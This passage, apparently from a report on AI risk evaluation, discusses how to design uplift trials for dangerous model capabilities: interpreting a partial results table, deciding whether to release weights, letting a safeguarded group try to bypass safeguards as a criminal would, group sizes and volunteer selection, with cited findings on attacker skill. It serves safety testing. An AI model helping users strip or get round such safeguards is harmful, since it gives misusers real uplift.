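| B | 10 succeed | 11 succeed | 12 succeed |
| C | 10 succeed | 38 succeed | 40 succeed |

Result A would favour keeping the weights private, because the safeguards prevent most of the help and anyone could remove them from a published copy. In result B the model hardly helps, so publishing it would add little risk, and people who judge models by tested capability would release it. Result C is the worst, because the model is dangerous and its safeguards barely work. Selling access to it is almost as risky as publishing it, unless the host can spot misusers and ban them in time.

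The group with safeguards must be allowed to try to bypass them, as a criminal would. Group size matters too. With 100 people in each group, chance could easily explain a gap between 10 and 15 successes, but almost certainly not one between 15 and 40.

Only the developer of a closed model can supply it without safeguards, so the trial requires the cooperation of a developer with a financial interest in the result. Anyone with the hardware and a laboratory can run the trial on an open model.

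Choosing the volunteers may be the hardest part, because a trial that recruited only students or only professionals might get a result that did not hold for the other group. Cisco Talos concluded that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what AI can do for them. Novices built tools that barely worked, while experts built very effective ones. Guru and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.28) between an attacker's technical skill and the other parts of Anthropic's risk score. Both findings can be true, because Anthropic's score measures how worrying the use of AI was and does not predict whether an attack would succeed.
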